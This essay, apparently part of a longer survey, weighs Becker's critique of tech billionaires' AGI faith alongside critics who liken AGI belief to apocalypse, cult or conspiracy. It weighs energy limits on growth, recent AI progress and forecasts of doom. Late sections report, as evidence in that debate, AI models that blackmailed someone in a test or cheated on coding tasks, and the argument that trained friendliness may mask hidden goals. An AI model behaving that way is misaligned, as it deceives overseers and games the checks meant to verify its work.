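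Manuel Del Río Rodríguez reports Thorstad's argument in *More Everything Forever*, a review for the Effective Altruism Forum of Becker's chapter on ethics. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Del Río Rodríguez objects that Becker attacks only a naive utilitarianism, in which good ends justify any means, whereas most utilitarians think people should almost always follow rules and be honest. He also complains that Becker says little about the movement's spending on malaria nets and cash transfers, or about MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord giving away up to 50% and 30% of their incomes. His objection is a good answer to the charge of moral licence for MacAskill and Ord, because they give up so much of their income for their beliefs. It is a weaker answer for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who set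 out to get rich for the movement's causes and whom a jury convicted of fraud.

Even when believers cite the future as an excuse, the belief may not be their motive. Becker told Truthdig, in *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, that the ideas give tech billionaires excuses for things they already want to do. He thinks most of the believers are sincere, including Kurzweil, and notes that Bezos has talked about space colonies since high school. But he also compares their ideas to the divine right of kings, and a king who stopped believing in divine right would still have wanted his throne. Becker also notes that large corporations have worked to block action on climate change, and they did not need AGI as an excuse. To show that the faith makes a difference, he would have to show that believers do things that equally rich sceptics do not, and none of these examples shows that.

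### How long growth can last

Becker calls belief in the singularity "a religion predicated on growth" (quoted in Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*), and his best scientific argument is that this growth must stop. The world now uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. If that use rises by 3% a year, it reaches *R* times today's level after ln(*R*) / ln(1.03) years.

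| Energy use equals | Power | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 8,700 | about 310 |
| The sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 1.9 × 10¹³ | about 1,030 |
| 100 billion suns, roughly the Milky Way | 3.8 × 10²⁵ TW | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | about 1,890 |

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math. As a more practical limit, he calculated that covering all the land on Earth with 20% efficient solar panels would provide about 7,000 TW, and that at 3% growth people would need all of it in about 200 years. A different growth rate would only change when people reached such limits. Murphy calculated that at 2.3% growth, starting from 12 TW, in about 1,350 years people would be using as much power as the sun produces.

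A new source of energy doesn't help for long either. At 3% growth, energy use doubles every 23 years, so a civilisation using all the energy from two suns would need four suns 23 years later. This is a serious problem for Bezos, who wants a trillion people to live in space stations because he thinks that staying on Earth would mean "stagnation" and energy rationing. Capturing all the sun's light would allow about 700 more years of growth, after which energy would still have to be rationed.

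The calculation rules out endless exponential growth in energy use. It is less conclusive about wealth, because wealth and energy use can grow at different rates. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts world economic growth since 1950 at 5% a year, faster than growth in energy use, partly because people learned to do more with each unit of energy. Murphy doubts that the economy can keep outpacing energy use forever. Energy use in the United States has already fallen below its old exponential curve, according to Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes*, and American life has not fallen into the stagnation that Bezos fears.

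The calculation also doesn't rule out AGI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a shortage of energy on the scale of the sun wouldn't prevent a machine from thinking as well as a person. An intelligence explosion would matter even if machines stopped improving after they overtook people. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky makes the limits of growth part of his case for expecting great changes. He argues that people are living in a very unusual period because there aren't enough atoms to sustain today's rate of growth. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he adds that growth could speed up sharply before it ends if machines took over the work that drives the economy.

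### AI since April 2025

In April 2025 Becker told Hendrix that Altman was wrong to expect AGI within four years. He predicted that the companies would say they had it, but that it would not be AGI "in a meaningful way". "It's going to suck," he said. A week later, he wrote in the *Guardian* that the billionaires had to believe AI could raise productivity and speed up scientific research "despite all evidence to the contrary".

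AI has improved a great deal since then. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, mostly in software, that it can complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. He released the proof in Lean, a language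 in which a computer checks every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Becker's remark about scientific research is therefore wrong. His reasons for doubting language models have also held up badly. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes how he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. It replied that people in Spain could also see the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai. Becker argued that such errors would continue until an AI understood how words relate to things, and that training on text written by other chatbots could make some models collapse. But a system that makes mistakes can still discover things if something else catches the mistakes, as Lean does in mathematics.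 Even if training on chatbot text has harmed some models, it has not stopped the best ones from improving.

Becker's forecast about AGI hasn't failed yet, since Altman's four years run until early 2029. Whether it fails depends on how AGI is defined. Soft Machines quotes a definition from Becker's book: a machine that can reproduce "any economically productive activity done by a human". A system that proves theorems falls far short of that, because so much paid work is physical. If AGI means doing most intellectual work as well as people, the gap is much smaller and closing quickly. Becker also predicted that companies would announce an AGI that wasn't a meaningful one, which lets him reject whatever they announce. His forecast would be easier to check if he had named a task that no AI would be able to do by 2029.

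In 2025 Becker relied partly on a survey, writing that 76% of AI researchers thought neural networks, the general design behind nearly all advanced AI, were fundamentally unsuitable for AGI. Farrell, apparently describing the same survey, says more cautiously that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that current approaches would lead to self-improving AGI soon. In either case, the survey measured what experts expected, and the results since then are better evidence. Becker's position was also milder in places than his interviews suggest. He told Riley that he considered the ideas about intelligence he had met in Silicon Valley foolish or doomed, but not the quest to build AI.

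This progress does not affect Becker's argument about Mars, where the radiation is too high, the gravity is too low and the soil is poisonous. It also does not change the limits on energy or show that a copy of Kurzweil would be the same person.

### Whether more intelligence would help

Becker also makes the political claim that the greatest problems facing humanity, among them global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war, are "social problems requiring social solutions", and that more intelligence probably won't solve them. Speaking to Hendrix, he supposed that Altman was right and a superintelligence arrived within four years. He said people already have most of the technology they need to deal with climate change but lack political agreement. A superintelligence could therefore solve the problem only by taking over the world, which nobody should want.

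AI progress alone cannot refute this, but Becker separates technical and social problems too sharply. Governments are easier to persuade to build clean power stations when these are cheaper than coal, so an answer to Altman's request for cheap clean energy would partly solve the political problem too. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review of Becker's book. He argues that what Becker calls social solutions are technologies too, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". That definition is so broad that the argument no longer contradicts Becker, who can accept that a treaty is a kind of technology and still doubt that a cleverer machine would get countries to sign it.

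Becker describes these problems partly as "problems of persuasion", and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading people. If so, it could change climate politics without seizing power, a possibility Becker leaves out. But whoever controlled it would decide what it persuaded people to believe, and a coal company could use one as easily as a climate campaign could. His question about whom the technology serves would then matter even more.

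### Impossible and dangerous

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He writes that nobody can call superintelligent AI "an impossible nerd fantasy" and also demand heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. He sees the same contradiction when Becker dismisses space settlement but warns that it will drain money from better causes. Ćirković says that vampires would be dangerous too, but he doesn't worry about them because they don't exist.

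The charge fails because Becker thinks the danger comes from pursuing the goal, not from reaching it. He told Hendrix that the singularity won't work but that its believers will "destroy the world along the way", by burning fuel for data centres and putting off action on the climate. Farrell's example of a futile project that does a lot of damage is the search for the Philosopher's Stone, on which the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money. His subjects would have been right to worry about the search even though no such stone exists. Space settlement could do similar harm, since money spent on a colony that never works is lost. Becker has not said that the singularity or space settlement will always be impossible, and he told Truthdig that people might live on Mars one day.

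Ćirković's objection to Becker's argument about Mars is stronger. Becker writes that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, people would be safer staying on Earth than moving to the base Musk wants to build, because everyone on Earth would probably die but everyone on Mars would definitely die without supplies. Ćirković replies that a colony would depend on Earth at first and could become independent later, so nobody should judge its whole future by today's plans. He is right that early dependence doesn't prove permanent dependence, but he offers little reason to think that a colony could become independent by 2050.

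Becker's position has another weakness, which Ćirković does not press. Because Becker is sure that superintelligence isn't coming, he treats warnings about it as part of the same fantasy as the promises. He continued to do so after his book came out. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf describes Becker's scathing review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Since 2025, AI progress has weakened the case for ignoring the warnings as much as the case for ignoring the promises. If superintelligence is possible within a few years, it could be dangerous once it arrives, and Becker's account deals only with the harm done in pursuing it.

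### Calvinists and capital

Farrell admires the book but thinks the faith may have been productive. He compares it to Calvinism as the sociologist Max Weber described it in the early twentieth century. Weber argued that Calvinists, who feared damnation, worked hard and saved their money, and so accumulated the first capital for modern industry. Farrell suggests that the hope of eternal life and limitless wealth may similarly have led people to build AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. He says that OpenAI's founders believed the singularity was near and persuaded rich people to pay for their work. He offers the comparison tentatively, adding, "Perhaps not."

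If Farrell is right, Becker's account of the faith could still be correct despite the progress he failed to foresee. Calvinists built prosperous businesses, but their success wasn't evidence for predestination. Likewise, believers in the singularity could build very capable machines and still be wrong about immortality. But Becker's complaint that the faith "offers nothing for the rest of us" would be harder to defend, because a medicine or a proof it produced would be useful to people who never shared it. Weber also thought that capitalism, once established, no longer needed the religion that had helped to start it. AI companies may already have reached that point, since investors who care only about profit now have enough reason to fund them.

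## Other critics: AGI belief as apocalypse, cult or conspiracy theory

Other critics distrust belief in AGI because they have heard stories like it before, and those stories did not come true. Set out in steps, their argument from resemblance is:

1. Belief in AGI shares certain features with apocalyptic movements, such as a fallen world, a coming upheaval and a paradise afterwards.
2. Beliefs with those features have usually proved false, or people have held them without good evidence.
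3. So belief in AGI deserves distrust.

### Stages, hells and acronyms

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes closest to making the whole argument. Thelot divides most stories about a violent end and a new beginning into six stages: the world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of what is coming, a time of trials follows, humanity comes close to destruction, somebody intervenes, and a utopia begins. In the AGI version, people have frail bodies and limited minds, and futurists promise that AI will free them. Mass unemployment follows, a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone, and AI researchers avert disaster by aligning it with human values. People then live forever as minds in a digital world. To show the track record of apocalyptic predictions, Thelot cites Wikipedia's list of predicted dates for the end of the world, which has more than 200 entries. Thelot concludes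 that warnings about AI should matter less to policymakers, and are more interesting as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, adds hell to the parallels between AGI belief and religion. In an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) in The MIT Press Reader, he describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. In the thought experiment, a future superintelligence that wants to do good would also want to have existed sooner. To make people build it faster, it would torture forever anyone who had heard of it and not helped. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the subject and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers. Epstein ranks the Basilisk above Levandowski's church in size and influence, but he gives no count of believers,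 and a ban on discussing an idea doesn't show that people accepted it. He thinks people return to such patterns because they are afraid of death, but this is a version of the function claim and doesn't support the second premise.

Torres and Gebru make the broadest comparison. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to help bring about the singularity, cosmists expect people to merge with technology, and "rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper traces the ideas to eugenics. Torres also likens the movement to a religion, saying in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling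 the AI race?* (2026) that it promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens", with cryonics for anyone who dies too soon.

Torres has some evidence that these movements influenced the companies. Altman, for example, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But the philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the account leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan raises a more damaging objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. Brennan accepts that people on opposite sides of the AI debate share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique. But an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. The features that look most religious,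 such as immortality and a home in the heavens, come mainly from transhumanism and its close relatives, so they hardly apply to somebody who expects AGI because machines keep passing harder tests.

### Cults and conspiracies

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, focuses mainly on evidence. She argues that policymakers treat some conclusions of an "AI cult" as settled fact, including that AI will transform work, the economy and world politics, but find its stranger beliefs, such as uploaded minds and a successor species, too bizarre to discuss. She opens with SpaceX, whose June 2026 pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the AI industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence.

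She is right that investors and governments should know what the people they trust believe. But she treats the ordinary forecasts as if they came from the strange ones, when they can rest on separate evidence. An official who has watched AI do office work can expect it to change that work without having an opinion about uploading.

"Cult" is also a doubtful word for this. It usually refers to a group that controls its members by demanding obedience to a leader or punishing dissent, not just one with strange beliefs. Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, and few cults would tolerate that much disagreement.

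In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares AGI to a conspiracy theory because nobody has defined it precisely and its predicted date keeps moving. Conspiracy theorists usually believe in a secret plot, though, whereas AI companies announce their plans publicly. The comparison is useful when applied to failed predictions. If believers can always explain these away, they hold the belief regardless of evidence. A new date alone does not show this, since a good forecaster also changes a date when the evidence changes.

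### What people say on Reddit

All these critics rely on prominent people and selected texts. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary people talk about AI in religious terms. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity, r/Transhumanism and r/Christianity, for phrases about AI as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual. For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to 10 comments on each. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 2,051 texts.

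They then used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, which produced 7,857 short statements. An algorithm repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and the model summarised each merged pair. This left 29 groups, which the researchers labelled with parts of a religion such as prophets, miracles and life after death.

The posts contain a lot of religious language. One user called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds". Others hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, or consulted ChatGPT like an oracle. Some Christians feared that joining brains to AI would produce the Antichrist. One person joked about being polite to chatbots in order to be spared in the revolution. Cheres and colleagues conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI.

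Their method cannot show how common such beliefs are. Anyone who searches for "worship AI" and "Church of AI" will find religious talk, however rare it is, and a model told to look for religious points will find some (here, nearly four per text). The researchers say that users' own religious language confirms that their framing arose "organically", but they had searched for that language. Some of their search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", were not religious. To measure how common the beliefs are, they would have needed a random sample of posts about AI and a way to separate jokes from sincere posts.

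The study provides even less evidence about people who build AI, because it did not identify any user's occupation. Online talk can show which images are circulating, and developers may adopt some of them, but it is no substitute for interviewing developers.

### How much a resemblance proves

Thelot's stages also fit some secular forecasts. Thelot suggests that in a secular story, scientists might provide the rescue by diverting an asteroid at the last second. Astronomers who saw a real asteroid coming would have a prophecy, a threat to humanity and a hope of rescue, and their forecast would be correct. Climate change fits too, with its damaged world, its warnings, its floods and droughts, and its promise of a clean economy. As Moynihan points out, opponents of the climate movement do call its scientists fanatics. But the scientists' evidence comes from measurements of gases and temperatures,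 which don't depend on religious stories about the end of the world.

Probability theory gives a way to say how much the resemblance should count. Let *F* stand for the apocalyptic features. Then:

odds that the forecast is true, given *F* = odds before × P(*F* if true) / P(*F* if false)

If 90% of false forecasts of a total transformation had these features, and 60% of true ones did, someone who gave a forecast an even chance should lower it to 40% after noticing them. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if most such forecasts have the features, whether or not they come true, noticing them should hardly change anyone's mind.

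The list of failed dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the entries come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and the reasons that dates based on scripture failed may not apply to dates based on trends in computing. Also, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any such list will contain only failures, however dangerous the world is. The list does show that many people can be confident that the end is near and be wrong.

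The argument would also discredit some of the people who use it. Torres expects that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres says a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate. Torres may have good reasons for these forecasts, as Yudkowsky may for his, but a reader has to examine those reasons to find out. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop quickly, has used the comparison against people who fear AI. After a man threw a firebomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the preachers of "an apocalypse cult".

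Some AGI forecasts resemble apocalyptic religion much more than others, as Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction shows. In an apocalypse, God completes a moral order by punishing the wicked, rewarding the good and revealing what history was for. Extinction, which in Moynihan's words "heralds only the ending of sense", ends any moral order because the only creatures known to make moral judgements disappear and the universe carries on without them.

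Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is necessary for paradise. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the cataclysm would rule paradise out because it would kill everyone, good and wicked alike, so believers could not enjoy being proved right. The hopeful forecasts of uploading and endless abundance are much closer to the Christian pattern. So are the views of some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and would accept the end of humanity as a step towards something greater. They professed "no affinity for biological humans" on one of their early websites.

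### Which forecasts anyone can check

Forecasts that AI will complete a particular task by a particular date are easy to check, and optimistic ones about software and mathematics have recently done well. Forecasts about AGI, like Becker's, are harder to check because they depend on how AGI is defined. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* gives several definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. The profit definition depends on what a system earns rather than what it can do, so a superintelligence given away for free would not qualify.

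After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said the age of AGI had begun. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, calls AGI a marketing term. Heaven and Monroe have a good case against the word, but their argument doesn't apply to forecasts that name a specific task.

Some forecasts, like Kurzweil's about uploaded people, would stay uncertain even after the technology arrived. Nobody could confirm that history had reached its final, perfect state either, because people could still disagree about it.

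Predictions of doom are the most disputed case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". The three have an interest in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs built by today's methods will develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone in pursuit of them. They say that chatbots' mostly friendly behavior is weak evidence against this, because companies trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could likewise be either generous or planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe in the poisoning plan without specific evidence.

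The comparison with a colleague is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for looking generous. If a company keeps adjusting a system until it behaves well, the system will behave well in most situations whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what those goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares then need some other evidence, and they offer a list of incidents, including AI models that blackmailed someone in a test or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so the incidents count against the theory of alien goals. That reply undermines their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because it treats the incidents as evidence against the theory.

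Nobody can test in advance whether safety methods will work on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers can try these methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages, during which people can find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. But they cannot test that expectation on a superintelligence either. One reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that dangerous behaviour might not show up until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can give reason for concern before there is any evidence. That is true, but an argument that something could happen falls well short of the near certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

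Both sides could still commit to predictions about earlier steps, such as whether safety fixes that work on one model keep working on stronger ones. Another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against AGI arriving soon. Bets on earlier steps would suit believers in doom better than bets on doom itself, because if doom came they could not collect their winnings.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

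Some critics suspect that warnings of an AI apocalypse serve the commercial interests of the people who make them. The warnings imply that the technology is powerful, and a company that issues them can present itself as the one to trust. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses tech "prophets" of saying that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, says the story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more cautiously that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, which could be true even if they are sincere.

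The marketing explanation fits badly with the comparison to religion, because people who only pretend to expect the end of the world are frauds and have no faith to study.

Statements by Anthropic researchers in September 2026 are evidence against the charge of fraud, at least for some staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

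Coxon's statements are harder to explain as marketing than those of people who stay in their jobs, because he gave up his and accused his employer of recklessness. In October, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 431* that something is happening inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". He may well mean it, but he also co-founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company.

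In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reports the September warnings but is unimpressed by them. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for ordinary people to understand, though he says the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone.

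He has a point, because sincere people can be wrong, and people in apocalyptic movements have also given up jobs and homes. Still, Coxon had worked inside both companies, so he is a good witness to how carefully they were working, though less of an authority on whether humanity will survive.

### An accusation or a question

Many believers may be sincere, and Van Geuns, writing in The Immanent Frame, would rather ask what attracts them than try to expose them. She says scholars of religion soon learn that trying to rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals". Her example is Torres, who grew up with evangelical talk of the end times, then joined the New Atheists, who wanted to free public life from religion, then took up the future of AI, and finally became its self-described "ardent apostate". Van Geuns thinks the same hope of a better world drew Torres at each stage, and that AI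 executives appeal to it now. Andreessen called his opponents a cult, but many sentences in his own manifesto begin "We believe".

Torres could reply that companies are acting on these beliefs now, and that people they may harm cannot wait for scholars to satisfy their curiosity. But van Geuns's approach also leads to criticism of the companies. In the manifestos of Altman and others, she finds a story in which everything earlier generations made becomes "scaffolding" for machine intelligence. Companies train their models on what humanity has written and drawn, then sell access to the result by subscription. She calls this a "startlingly literal transfer of ownership", and people could object to it even if they believed every forecast about AGI.
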